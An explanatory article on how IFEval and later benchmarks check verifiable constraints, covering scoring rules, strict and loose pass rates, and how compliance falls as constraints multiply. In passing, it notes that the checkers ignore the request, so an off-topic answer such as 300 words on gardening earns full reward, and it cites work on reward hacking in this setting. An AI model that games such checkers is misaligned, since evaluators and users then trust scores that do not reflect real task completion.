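# Measuring whether language models follow instructions exactly: per-constraint pass rates and what they show

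## What does it mean to follow a constraint strictly?

People often attach conditions to what they ask of a language model, such as a word limit, a required keyword, a file format or a ban on certain words. Instruction-following tests measure how often a model meets such conditions, and some tests use only conditions that a short computer program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these, Google's IFEval. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI followed with IFBench in 2025. According to Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, the evaluation platform Artificial Analysis and the technical reports of several leading models use IFBench scores as their only measure of instruction following.

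In IFEval and IFBench, following a constraint strictly means meeting it in full, because both benchmarks score each constraint only as pass or fail. An answer of 299 words fails a 300-word minimum, and so does an answer of 50. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) instead scores wording and format on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, so a near miss can earn partial credit.

### The request and its constraints

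One of IFEval's prompts concerns Raymond III, a twelfth-century count of Tripoli, which was then a crusader state. It combines one task with three conditions:

- summarise the Wikipedia page on Raymond III;
- write at least 300 words;
- use no commas;
- highlight at least three sections in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which asterisks around a phrase mark emphasis.

The first item is the request, the task without any conditions on the form of the answer. The other three are constraints, conditions the response must meet. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a ready-to-run version of the test on a UK government code site, shows this prompt with a label for each constraint: no comma, number of highlighted sections, and number of words.

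The line between a request and its constraints is partly a matter of convention. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) sorts constraints into eight types. One type covers whether the response is the right kind of text, such as a summary rather than a tutorial, and another covers whether it stays faithful to its source. Under that scheme, the Raymond prompt would have at least five constraints. IFEval has no check for either of the extra two, so under IFEval both count as part of the request.

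A verifiable constraint is one that a simple deterministic program can check, where "deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same result. The program, called a checker (or "verifier" in many papers), returns pass or fail for one constraint on one response. It checks the ban on commas by searching for a single character, and the length constraint by splitting the response into words, counting them and comparing the count with 300. Yoon and colleagues write the checker as v(c, y), which equals 1 if the response y satisfies the constraint c and 0 if it does not. The request, x in their notation, is not an input, so 300 comma-free words about gardening with three highlighted phrases would pass all three checks whatever the request was about.

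A pass rate is the share of checks that a model's responses pass across a whole test. Response quality is how well a response answers the request, regardless of whether it meets the constraints. For the Raymond prompt, quality would depend on whether the response accurately describes his regency in Jerusalem and his part in the defeat at Hattin, and whether it reads like a summary.

### Why a near miss can be useless

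A person who wanted 300 words on Raymond III would probably not mind 290, but software tolerates less deviation. In *We Need Structured Output*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 51 professionals at a large technology company, most of them software engineers, and collected 134 cases in which respondents wanted to control the form of a model's output. Of these cases, 26.1% called for a standard or custom format, 23.9% for a choice from a fixed list, 16.4% for valid JSON (a text format that programs use to exchange data), and 16.4% for a length limit.

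Respondents' reasons were mostly practical. Text that does not fit its box in an app is usually discarded, and a YouTube Shorts title cannot exceed 100 characters. A developer who sorts film reviews by sentiment wants the single word "Positive", because the code that reads the answer may fail to parse it if an explanation follows. Respondents described writing extra code to catch malformed output, or requesting several responses and checking them until they found a valid one. The survey covers only professional users at one company, and casual users may care much less.

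Stronger models still have this problem. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a data format in the prompt and checked whether their outputs followed it. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. In one, a model had to produce an identifier for something whose name was a street address, and it returned "888_7th_avenue". This matched the name, but the software rejected it because the format required a letter at the start. The most common fault was a Markdown code fence, a line of backticks before and after the JSON. After Verma removed the fences from 681 outputs, only 48.0% passed. The rest had other faults, mostly fields that were too long.

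Verma's overall failure rate of 28% includes retries, so it is not the chance that a first attempt fails. He also left out the modes in which a provider forces the output into a valid structure. These modes prevent many syntax errors, but they do not enforce every rule a developer may want, such as agreement between two fields.

A correct answer can be unusable if it is in the wrong format. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), small models solved a substantial share of mathematics problems, but with a plain prompt none of their answers was both correct and in the required JSON format.

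It is harder to say how much of this matters in ordinary business use. The best evidence is in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026), which draws on traffic from more than 200 internal applications at the company T-Tech. Three annotators assigned a primary type of failure to each of 2,500 sampled responses. Violations of structure, data format or length accounted for 21.0% of failures, and other broken instructions, such as a wrong tone or a forbidden word, for 16.9%. Together they slightly exceeded the largest single category, wrong classifications, at 36.0%. These figures are shares of failures, not of all traffic, and they are rough, since the annotators' agreement was 0.62 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce.

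### Funny tones and commas

Zhou and colleagues use "write with a funny tone" as their example of an instruction with no clear standard. The ban on commas has one, since two readers who disagree about whether a response contains a comma can check the text. If they disagree about whether a limerick is funny, both may have understood the instruction, and checking the text again won't settle the question. A programmer could count exclamation marks or search for stock jokes, but that would only test for those features.

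IFEval's prompts still contain many such wishes. In one, the user wants a limerick about a man named Dave that mothers will find funny and that must end with the phrase "Yes Mom, I am Dave." A checker can compare the last words of the response with that phrase, but none of IFEval's 25 constraint types covers humour, so whether the limerick is funny doesn't affect whether it passes.

The survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that the constraints users want followed exactly are not always the ones a program can check. Most respondents wanted exact compliance when the model had to stay on a topic or avoid inventing facts, neither of which a simple program can verify. Most accepted an approximate length, although a program can count length exactly. Respondents also wanted exact compliance with formats and fixed lists, which a program can check. The strictness of a test like IFEval thus seems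 to come partly from what programs can check, and only partly from what users need.

### People, LLM judges and programs

There are broadly three ways to decide whether a response meets a constraint. A person can read the response, a second language model (called an LLM judge) can grade it, or a checking program can test it.

People can assess anything they can understand, including tone, accuracy and whether a summary of Raymond's life leaves out the important parts. But they are slow and expensive, and different groups of readers may reach different verdicts. The differences can be small when the questions are clear. Lee and colleagues had three annotators label whether the same responses satisfied, partly satisfied or violated each constraint, and the annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.88.

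An LLM judge costs far less than a human reader and can also assess meaning, so it is the usual choice for open-ended requirements. However, its verdicts can be wrong and inconsistent. On the 653 constraints in *MCJudgeBench*, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google matched the human labels in 77% to 86% of cases. They tended to mark partly satisfied constraints as satisfied. Lee and colleagues then ran each judge five times on the same material with random sampling on. The verdict changed at least once on 3% to 15% of the constraints, depending on the model and its settings, and on 24% and 35% for two small open models. With random sampling off, reordering the constraint list or altering the layout of the grading prompt still changed 3% to 9% of the commercial judges' verdicts.

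A checker takes almost no compute to run and gives the same verdict every time. It is also more accurate than an LLM judge on the constraints it can test. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two methods with human annotators on 1,000 constraints. One method used a single LLM judge for every constraint. The other used scripts to check length, format and keywords, and an LLM judge to check meaning. That judge was a different model from the one under test.

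| Kind of constraint | Single LLM judge: agreement with people | Split method: agreement with people | Tool in the split method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 71.2% | 100.0% | script |
| Formatting | 84.5% | 99.8% | script |
| Keywords | 91.0% | 100.0% | script |
| Meaning | 86.4% | 92.1% | separate LLM judge |

The single judge did worst on length, missing almost one in five violations, even though length is the easiest of the four for a program to check. The study used models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, so the gap in counting may well have narrowed since. Still, there is little reason to pay for a language model to count words when a few lines of code can do it.

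A checker tests only what its rule covers. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that in data extraction, even models whose output had the required structure more than 97% of the time filled in 17% to 31% of the values incorrectly. A program that checked only the structure would have approved nearly all of that output.

Zhou and colleagues weighed the same options in 2023. They wrote that human evaluation takes time and money, and that its results are hard to reproduce because they depend on a particular set of annotators. Evaluation by a language model, they added, depends on the evaluator being correct, which nobody can guarantee, and a weak evaluator gives misleading results. They therefore restricted the test to instructions that a simple, interpretable program could check, and wrote 541 prompts around them. They acknowledged that very few instructions are verifiable in every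 case, because odd formatting can always confuse a program. They also chose constraint types that were either easy to verify or common in real applications, so a type could qualify just by being easy to verify, as the ban on commas probably did.

The three options have not changed much since. *CCR-Bench* (2026) describes them in nearly the same terms, crediting people with nuance and programs with standardisation and scale. But researchers now often combine them. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, code checks format and wording, while an LLM judge checks meaning and legal or business requirements. On a sample of 250 responses, the judge's agreement with human experts was 0.82, compared with 0.94 between the two experts.

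Programs can also check constraints in some real prompts, not just in invented ones like IFEval's. Tsymboi and colleagues had a language model extract constraints from prompts in T-Tech's traffic and write a checker for each, then discarded every checker that failed a series of tests. About a third of the sampled prompts yielded a checker that passed. A more careful programmer might have been able to write working checkers for some of the others, so the achievable share could be higher.

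Cheap and repeatable verdicts have a second use, in training. In reinforcement learning a model writes responses, each response earns a number called a reward, and the training adjusts the model so that highly rewarded responses become more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the variant in which a program sets the reward by confirming that the output is correct or compliant, and for instruction following the program can simply be the checkers from a test. Yoon and colleagues give the usual reward for a response to a prompt with n constraints as the share that it satisfies:

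r = (1/n) × [v(c₁, y) + … + v(cₙ, y)]

A 280-word summary of Raymond's life, with three highlighted sections and no commas, would receive a reward of two thirds. The 300 words about gardening would receive the full reward of 1.

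## How does IFEval decide whether a constraint was met?

An IFEval prompt comes with a label for each constraint and with settings, which for the Raymond prompt are 3 (highlighted sections) and 300 (words). The scoring script that Google Research (2024) released runs the checker for each label on the model's response and records true or false. The script doesn't interpret the prompt, so only the model under test has to understand instructions such as "Do not use any commas".

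### The 25 constraint types

A constraint type is a template with blanks, such as "at least N words", and the settings fill the blanks. Zhou and colleagues list 25 types in nine groups.

| Group | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word N times |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole response in a given language |
| Length | 4 | Write at least N words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Include at least N placeholders in square brackets, such as [address] |
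| Detectable format | 6 | Put the entire output in JSON |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word, then answer it |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only lowercase letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase and add nothing after it |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

The script also prints a pass rate for each group of constraint types, but some groups cover much more than others. The "punctuation" score only measures whether a model avoids commas, while the "detectable format" score combines bullet points, titles, highlights, numbered sections, JSON and fixed lists of options. Some constraint types, such as JSON, length limits and a choice from a list, match what the developers surveyed by Liu and colleagues wanted. Others probably come up rarely outside a test, such as giving two different responses separated by six asterisks.

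### Building the 541 prompts

The simplest way to build such a test would be to take a task like "write an essay" and add several constraints from the list. Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with this. The constraints could conflict, as when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if every prompt used the same wording for a constraint, a high score might only show that a model copes well with that wording. They therefore worked in four steps:

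1. They generated base prompts and appended one to three randomly selected constraints to each.
2. They gave a language model a few examples of illogical prompts, used it to find others, and removed them.
3. They used a language model in the same way to rephrase the remaining prompts.
4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one at a time.

The released code also contains a table of constraint types that can't be combined, in a file called *instructions registry*. Its first entries prevent a prompt from having two constraints of the same keyword type.

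The random selection in the first step produced some constraints that test very little. In one prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, including the name, location and year, in "less than 487 words". The sample answer that Zhou and colleagues print has about a dozen words, and a model would have to write about a page to break the limit.

Rephrasing a constraint can also change its meaning. Its label stays the same, so the checker would still test the original meaning. Only the final manual edit guards against this.

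Most of the finished prompts have only one constraint. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, count 305 prompts with one, 179 with two and 57 with three. That makes 834 constraints across 541 prompts, or about 1.5 per prompt. The Raymond prompt is one of the 57 with three constraints.

### Three checkers, step by step

Google published a set of tests for its checkers, each of which pairs a sample text with the verdict that the checker should return. They show how the checkers behave in detail. In plain steps, three of them work like this:

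```
Word count
  count the words in the response
  "at least N":   pass if the count is N or more
  "less than N":  pass if the count is below N

No commas
  search the response for a comma
  pass if there is none

Exact ending
  trim blank space from the response and the phrase
  ignore the difference between capitals and lowercase
  pass if the response ends with the phrase
```

Even counting words requires deciding what a word is. In Google Research's *instructions_util_test.py* (2024), a hyphenated word counts as two. Most word processors count it as one, so a response that shows as 295 words in a word processor could still pass a 300-word minimum if it contained five or more hyphenated words. Sentences are harder to count because full stops also appear in abbreviations. The sentence counter handles at least the common cases. For example, it finds two sentences, not five or six, in a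 text that mentions "Ph.D. students" and a ".com website".

The comma checker is the simplest of the 25. It fails any response that contains a comma, whether the comma separates two clauses or is part of a number, as in "30,000 soldiers."

The exact-ending checker ignores capitalization, but it fails a response that has text after the required phrase. In Google Research's *instructions test* (2024), the required phrase is "This is the end." and a response that finishes with "this is the end." is expected to pass. A limerick that ended "yes mom, i am dave." would therefore satisfy the prompt about Dave. When the required ending is "This will fail." and the response adds "Paris is cool." after it, the checker returns false.

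The Raymond prompt also needs the highlight checker, which counts stretches of text enclosed in single or double asterisks. In one test, a response lists four numerical methods with an asterisk before each but a closing asterisk after only one, so it fails a minimum of two highlights. A response that marked its sections with Markdown headings and used no asterisks would also fail.

### Tolerance inside the checkers

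Zhou and colleagues wrote the checkers to allow for common variations, as Google's tests show. Bullet points may start with a hyphen, although the constraint describes asterisks. A postscript may start in the middle of a line, and "P. S." with a space counts as "P.S." A Spanish response may mention McDonald's. Words are banned only as whole words, so a response that must avoid "gene" may still contain "Generative".

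These allowances seem reasonable, but others are more lenient than the prompt. One constraint tells the model to answer with one of a fixed set of options, such as "My answer is no." A test response passes even though it follows that answer with two sentences about still being under development and striving to be the best chatbot it can be. A developer whose code accepts only the option would have to reject that response. Another test response passes with a further question to the user after its postscript, even though the postscript is supposed to come at the end.

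The test file also covers a few constraint types outside the published 25. One was supposed to check that a response rephrases a given paragraph, and its checker counted the words the two texts shared. In one test, the paragraph describes Google's business, the permitted overlap is zero to five words, and the response "I like candy." is expected to pass. A program can easily count shared words, but the count is almost no evidence of whether one text rephrases another.

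### Strict and loose scoring

Under strict scoring, the checker reads the response exactly as the model wrote it. In the notation from the previous section, where v(c, y) is 1 if response y satisfies constraint c and 0 if it does not:

strict(c, y) = v(c, y)

Google's script also counts an empty response as failing every constraint. Without this rule, a model that returned nothing would pass the comma ban and every upper limit on length.

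Zhou and colleagues found that strict scoring still produced false fails, in which a response does what the user wanted but the checker returns false. In their example, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model writes the last part in bold: "P.S. \*\*I do like the cake\*\*". The words are right, but the asterisks prevent a match. Loose scoring deals with such cases by cleaning up the response before checking it. There are three clean-up operations:

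- delete the asterisks that Markdown uses for bold and italics;
- delete the first line, which may be an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:";
- delete the last line, which may be a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

Each operation can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the response: the original, three versions with one operation, three with two, and one with all three. If t₁(y) to t₈(y) are the eight versions, the loose verdict is the best result that any of them achieves:

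loose(c, y) = max[v(c, t₁(y)), …, v(c, t₈(y))]

The original response is one of the eight versions that loose scoring checks, so a constraint that passes under strict scoring always passes under loose scoring. A comment in the script describes the loose function as a test for "an upper bound for following instructions".

Two details of the script make loose scoring more generous than this description suggests. A "line" is everything up to the next line break, and models usually put line breaks only between paragraphs, so deleting the last line can remove a 100-word paragraph. The script also checks the eight versions separately for each constraint, so one constraint can pass on the original and another on a shortened version, and both count.

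### A worked example

Suppose the Raymond prompt asked for at least 40 words instead of 300, with the other two constraints unchanged, and a model wrote this:

```
Sure, here is a short summary of his life:
*Raymond III* was count of Tripoli from 1152 to 1187.
He served as *regent of Jerusalem* for the young Baldwin V.
He escaped from the *defeat at Hattin* in 1187 and died later that year.
```

The response has 44 words, three highlights and one comma, which comes after "Sure". Here are the verdicts for all eight versions.

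| Version | Words | At least 40 words | No commas | At least 3 highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 44 | pass | fail | pass |
| Without first line | 35 | fail | pass | pass |
| Without last line | 30 | fail | fail | fail |
| Without first and last lines | 21 | fail | pass | fail |
| Without asterisks | 44 | pass | fail | fail |
| Without asterisks or first line | 35 | fail | pass | fail |
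| Without asterisks or last line | 30 | fail | fail | fail |
| Without asterisks, first line or last line | 21 | fail | pass | fail |

Strict scoring uses only the top row. The response meets two of its three constraints, and the prompt as a whole fails.

Under loose scoring, a response meets a constraint if that constraint's column has at least one pass. All three columns do, so the prompt passes. But no single row has three passes, because the opening line breaks the comma ban and removing it leaves the response five words short. None of the clean-ups would therefore give a user a compliant summary, although the loose verdict suggests otherwise.

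### False passes

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring could create false passes, in which the script returns true for a response that breaks a constraint. They mention a response of the wrong length that passes once its first line is removed. The error can be large when the constraint is an upper limit. If a prompt asks for fewer than 100 words and the model writes two 60-word paragraphs, deleting either one leaves 60 words, so the 120-word response passes.

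Exact counts have a similar problem. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points and the model gives four, with the fourth as the last line. Loose scoring also checks the response without its last line, which leaves three bullet points, so the constraint passes. Loose scoring also makes bans and upper limits easier to pass, but not minimum word counts, because none of the clean-ups can add words.

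Loose scoring may also reverse some strict failures that were real. The bold postscript was clearly a false failure, at least for a person reading the email. An opening like "Sure, here it is:" is harmless to a reader who only wants the text below it, but it can break a program that takes the whole response as input, much as the code fences did in Verma's tests. The strict verdict is right for that use. Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict score, not a replacement.

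### Scores from 2023 to 2026

For the first IFEval results, Zhou and colleagues collected responses from PaLM 2 S, a small version of Google's main language model at the time, in August 2023 and from OpenAI's GPT-4 that November. They reported the share of prompts whose constraints were all met (the whole-prompt pass rate) and the share of all constraints that were met (the per-constraint pass rate).

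| Model | Whole-prompt, strict | Whole-prompt, loose | Per-constraint, strict | Per-constraint, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

They warned against a direct comparison, since the two models differed greatly in size.

The pass rates work out to 416 of the 541 prompts for GPT-4 under strict scoring and 429 under loose scoring, and to 233 and 254 for PaLM 2 S. Loose scoring reversed 13 of GPT-4's 125 failures and 21 of PaLM 2 S's 308. Deleting a line or some asterisks did not repair most of the failures. The totals do not show how many of the reversed verdicts corrected a false fail and how many created a false pass.

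"The IFEval score" can mean different things because IFEval has four rates. Inspect Evals averages all four, while the documentation of another test suite, EvalScope, lists the strict whole-prompt rate as its main metric. On the 2023 responses, GPT-4 would score 81.3% by the first method and 76.9% by the second. PaLM 2 S would score 51.2% and 43.1%, a wider gap. Comparing two published scores is therefore of little use unless both are based on the same measure.

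IFEval scores have since risen a long way. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, write that frontier models now score near perfect. They give no figures, and the three developers' reports they cite date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact level in late 2026 is uncertain. Models have improved considerably since those reports, so scores have very likely risen further.

Results for small models suggest the same. One of Wei and colleagues' models, with at most eight billion parameters, had an average success rate of 81.4% on IFEval over 16 sampled responses per prompt. It had learned by imitating a second model, which had trained on 29 constraint types, none of them among IFEval's 25. The 2023 evaluation used different sampling, so the comparison with GPT-4 is rough, but a model small enough to run on a single graphics card now seems to match or exceed the best result in the original paper.

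IFEval no longer separates the strongest models well because their scores are near the top of the scale. Each prompt counts for 0.18 percentage points of the whole-prompt rate, so a model at 97% has passed only about 11 more prompts than a model at 95%. Xu and colleagues give this saturation as a reason for building a harder test, and it may also be why several developers now report IFBench instead.

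## Why is each constraint checked separately, and how are the results added up?

For each response, IFEval's script records a separate verdict on each constraint and combines the verdicts only at the end. Later tests such as IFBench do the same.

### Reasons for separate verdicts

Whether a response meets one constraint is easier to settle than whether it follows the instructions as a whole, a question that leaves room for a lenient reading. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments with the results of checkers on prompts that had five constraints each. GPT-4o rated 81.5% of the responses as meeting all five, compared with 57.4% according to the checkers.

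Separate verdicts also show where a model goes wrong. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.996 out of 1 for avoiding forbidden keywords but only 0.602 for keeping its text within a set range of reading difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, scored lower on keywords (0.822) but higher on reading difficulty (0.774), which a single overall score would have hidden. Separate verdicts also show which constraint a single response broke. One prompt in ComplexIF, the test by Xu and colleagues, asks for a poem in which each sentence begins with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 failed this constraint when it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", but it met the poem's other constraint.

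A third benefit is credit for partial compliance. A response that meets two of three constraints and one that meets none both fail as a whole, but the first is better, and a developer trying to improve a model needs to tell them apart.

Finally, once each constraint has its own label and settings, a program can compare the constraints before any model sees the prompt and reject sets that contradict themselves. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) drew up to twelve constraints at a time from a pool of 36 types. Some combinations were arithmetically impossible. For example, a text of exactly 50 words cannot have six sentences of at least ten words each. Screening matters more as the sets grow, and the program rejected about 32% of random sets of four constraints and about 98% of random sets of twelve. Without it, most failures on the largest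 sets would have come from impossible prompts rather than from the models' limits in following instructions.

The script checks each constraint separately, but one prompt can contain several constraints. The Raymond prompt has three, so the script checks the same response three times. A test could instead send three prompts with one constraint each. That would show whether a model can avoid commas when that is the only constraint, but not whether it still avoids them when it must also meet a word count and highlight sections.

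### The two pass rates

The two pass rates in IFEval's results add up the same verdicts in different ways:

```
per-constraint pass rate = constraints met / all constraints in the test
whole-prompt pass rate   = prompts with every constraint met / all prompts
```

A model's per-constraint pass rate doesn't determine its whole-prompt pass rate. Suppose a test has ten prompts with two constraints each, and a model misses two of the 20 constraints. Its per-constraint rate is 90%. Its whole-prompt rate is also 90% if both misses are in the same prompt, but 80% if they are in different prompts.

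Which rate matters depends on the use. The per-constraint rate is a fair guide for someone who edits every draft by hand, because each constraint the model meets saves a little work. It is also the better rate for a developer looking for weak spots, especially when broken down by constraint type. But suppose a company has a model summarise incoming contracts and feeds the summaries straight into a database, which rejects any record with a missing field, an overlong title or a wrongly formatted date. That company needs the whole-prompt rate, because a single fault loses the record.

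It also needs that rate for prompts like its own, which may have far more constraints than IFEval's average of 1.5. Prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test for agents (systems in which a model carries out multi-step tasks), average about 11.9 constraints.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the probability that a model meets a given constraint. If constraints pass or fail independently, so that missing one makes it neither more nor less likely that the model misses another, the probability of meeting two is p × p, and the probability of meeting all n is:

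P(all n met) = pⁿ

| Per-constraint rate (p) | 1 constraint | 3 constraints | 6 constraints | 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.0% | 72.9% | 53.1% | 28.2% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 85.7% | 73.5% | 54.0% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 88.6% |

At twelve constraints, a model that meets 95% of them would thus fail almost half of its prompts.

IFEval provides a first test of the formula, because Zhou and colleagues reported both pass rates for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S. It has 305 prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three, so the expected number of prompts passed is 305p + 179p² + 57p³.

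| | GPT-4 (p = 0.8357) | PaLM 2 S (p = 0.5576) |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint: 305p | 254.9 | 170.1 |
| Two constraints: 179p² | 125.0 | 55.7 |
| Three constraints: 57p³ | 33.3 | 9.9 |
| Predicted prompts passed | 413 (76.4%) | 236 (43.5%) |
| Actual prompts passed | 416 (76.9%) | 233 (43.1%) |

The prediction is off by three prompts in each case, in opposite directions, which is well within sampling error.

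This is some evidence against strong clustering. If a model always met either all of a prompt's constraints or none of them, and p were the same for every constraint, GPT-4's whole-prompt rate would equal its per-constraint rate of 83.6%. But IFEval is a weak test of the formula because more than half of its prompts have a single constraint, and for those the formula just gives p.

The calculation also assumes the same p for every constraint, and the fit would look much the same if that were false. Suppose GPT-4 met 90% of constraints that stood alone. To keep its overall rate at 83.57%, it would have to meet about 80% of the rest, and the formula would then predict a whole-prompt rate of 77.2%. Suppose instead that it met only 77% of the constraints that stood alone and about 87% of the rest. The prediction would be 75.7%. Both predictions are close to the actual 76.9%, though the two cases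 are very different. So the fit can't show whether a constraint gets harder when others are added, which is what matters for a prompt with ten or twelve constraints.

### Five, eight and twelve constraints

Harada and colleagues tested this by attaching between one and ten compatible constraints to each of 216 IFEval requests, so that the number of constraints changed while the request stayed the same. They then predicted the whole-prompt rate at ten constraints in two ways. Multiplying the pass rates that the constraints had when each stood alone missed the true rate by 34 percentage points on average, while multiplying the pass rates they had alongside nine others missed by only 2 points. Independence was therefore a good approximation, but pass rates measured on single constraints were poor estimates of the p in the formula.

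The drop can be extreme. In a companion test on short Python programs, one constraint limited the length of each line. When that was the only constraint, Gemini 1.5 Pro met it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other style rules in the prompt, Gemini's rate fell to 20% and Claude's to 2%. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

Vasileva tested 15 newer models on prompts with one to twelve constraints. The average per-constraint pass rate was about 72% for a single constraint, and each further constraint multiplied it by about 0.92. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of them on average and all eight in 5.7% of prompts.

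Putting 40.7% into the formula gives less than 0.1%, far below 5.7%. Part of the gap comes from averaging over models. GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of constraints at that level and Kimi K2.6 only 14.7%, and a few strong models can account for most of the complete successes. Applying the formula to each model's own rate and then averaging gives about 1.5%. The rest of the gap suggests that failures cluster within responses. The correlation between two constraints averaged only 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together, so Vasileva calls them "nearly independent". But eight constraints make 28 pairs, so weak correlations can add up, and some pairs were more strongly correlated. An exact number of sentences and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, had a correlation of 0.50, because a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks both.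 Refusals probably contribute too, since a refusal misses most constraints at once, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts that they failed.

### Hundreds of keywords

The largest numbers of constraints come from IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* Models must write a professional business report that includes a given set of exact words, such as "accountability", and each word counts as one constraint. The words come from a list of 500 that the researchers extracted from US companies' annual filings, and the number required rises from 10 to 500 in steps of 10. They ran 20 models five times at each step and measured the share of required words that appeared.

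With 500 words, the best model included 68%. The models declined in three ways:

- o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before they answer, stayed near perfect up to 150 words or more and then fell away;
- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost ground steadily;
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped early and levelled off, as did others like them, at between 7% and 15%.

When there were many constraints, most errors were omissions rather than near misses such as "accountable". The words also differ in difficulty, as *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out, so Jaroslawicz and colleagues balanced easy and hard words across runs.

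These are all per-constraint rates. With 500 constraints, the whole-prompt rate would be close to zero for almost any model, since even a model that included each required word with 99% probability would include all 500 in fewer than 1% of its reports.

The limits have since risen considerably. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, by Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, describes a rerun in May 2026. Three of the original models produced much the same curves as before. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the list to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 dipped at 4,000 but still included 99% of the words at 5,000.

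Vasileva's results seem to conflict with this, since the same GPT-5.5 met only 53% of constraints when it had twelve. The difference is probably due to the kind of constraint. A required word can go almost anywhere and leaves the rest of the text free, while an exact sentence count or a ban on repeating any word affects every line. In Vasileva's data, pass rates fell twice as fast for constraints on structure as for constraints on wording. Some of the decline also came from the limit on output length, since DeepSeek V4 Pro handled more constraints when Vasileva raised its limit. There is no single number of instructions that a model can follow, and a figure from a keyword test is weak evidence of how it will handle a prompt full of structural rules.

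### Constraints spread over a conversation

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites IFScale and Harada and colleagues in describing the decline in pass rates as constraints are added as robust and repeatedly replicated. That is fair for the whole-prompt rate, but the per-constraint rate doesn't always fall, with ComplexIF the main exception.

The part of ComplexIF that programs can check has 1,245 tasks. Each is a conversation with four to ten user messages, in which the user states one to three of IFBench's constraints at different points. Only the last response counts, and it must meet all of them. These are the averages for the 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested:

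| Constraints in the task | Tasks | Per-constraint rate | Whole-prompt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 40.1% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 215 | 37.6% | 12.5% |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of all tasks.

The per-constraint rate stays roughly level, so nearly all of the decline in this test comes from having to meet several constraints at once. The rate may stay level partly because of how Xu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, and a set of three hard constraints is less likely to pass that filter than one hard constraint. The three-constraint tasks may therefore contain easier constraints.

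Xu and colleagues also found that every model scored higher than the formula predicts, by 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 60.5% of constraints in tasks with three, so its predicted whole-prompt rate was 22.1%, but its actual rate was 31.6%. They attribute the difference to tasks that make every constraint hard to meet, so that failures are concentrated in the same tasks. Multiplying per-constraint rates therefore seems to somewhat underestimate the whole-prompt rate, provided that the rates come from prompts with the same number of constraints.

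Conversation length had no detectable effect on the pass rate. The rate rose by 0.53 points per extra user message, with a standard error of 0.46, and models met constraints from the opening message as often as those from later ones. These conversations had at most ten user messages. Xu and colleagues mention another test, SEQUOR, in which accuracy fell over 50 turns.

### The order of the constraints

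The formula gives the same result whatever the order of the constraints, since p × q equals q × p, but a model's performance can depend on that order. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) gave each of 200 requests ten different sets of seven constraints and presented every set in 12 orders, ranging from easiest first to hardest first. They ranked difficulty by how often models failed each constraint type.

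Listing the hardest constraints first worked best. Llama 3 8B met 53.3% of constraints when the easiest came first and 61.0% when the hardest came first, and its whole-prompt pass rate rose from 1.95% to 3.5%. The pass rate for punctuation constraints rose from 23.3% to 53.1%, but the rate for required openings and endings fell from 62.9% to 57.4%. When the user added the constraints one message at a time, the best and worst orders differed by about 25 points for two of the models.

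The models in that study were mostly small and are now old, and other studies found that a constraint's position in the list had little effect. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between position and pass rate with ten constraints per prompt. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found almost no correlation either. In IFScale, the models were hardly more likely to miss later words than earlier ones when the list was short. The difference was largest at around 150 to 200 words, then shrank as the models began to miss words throughout the list.

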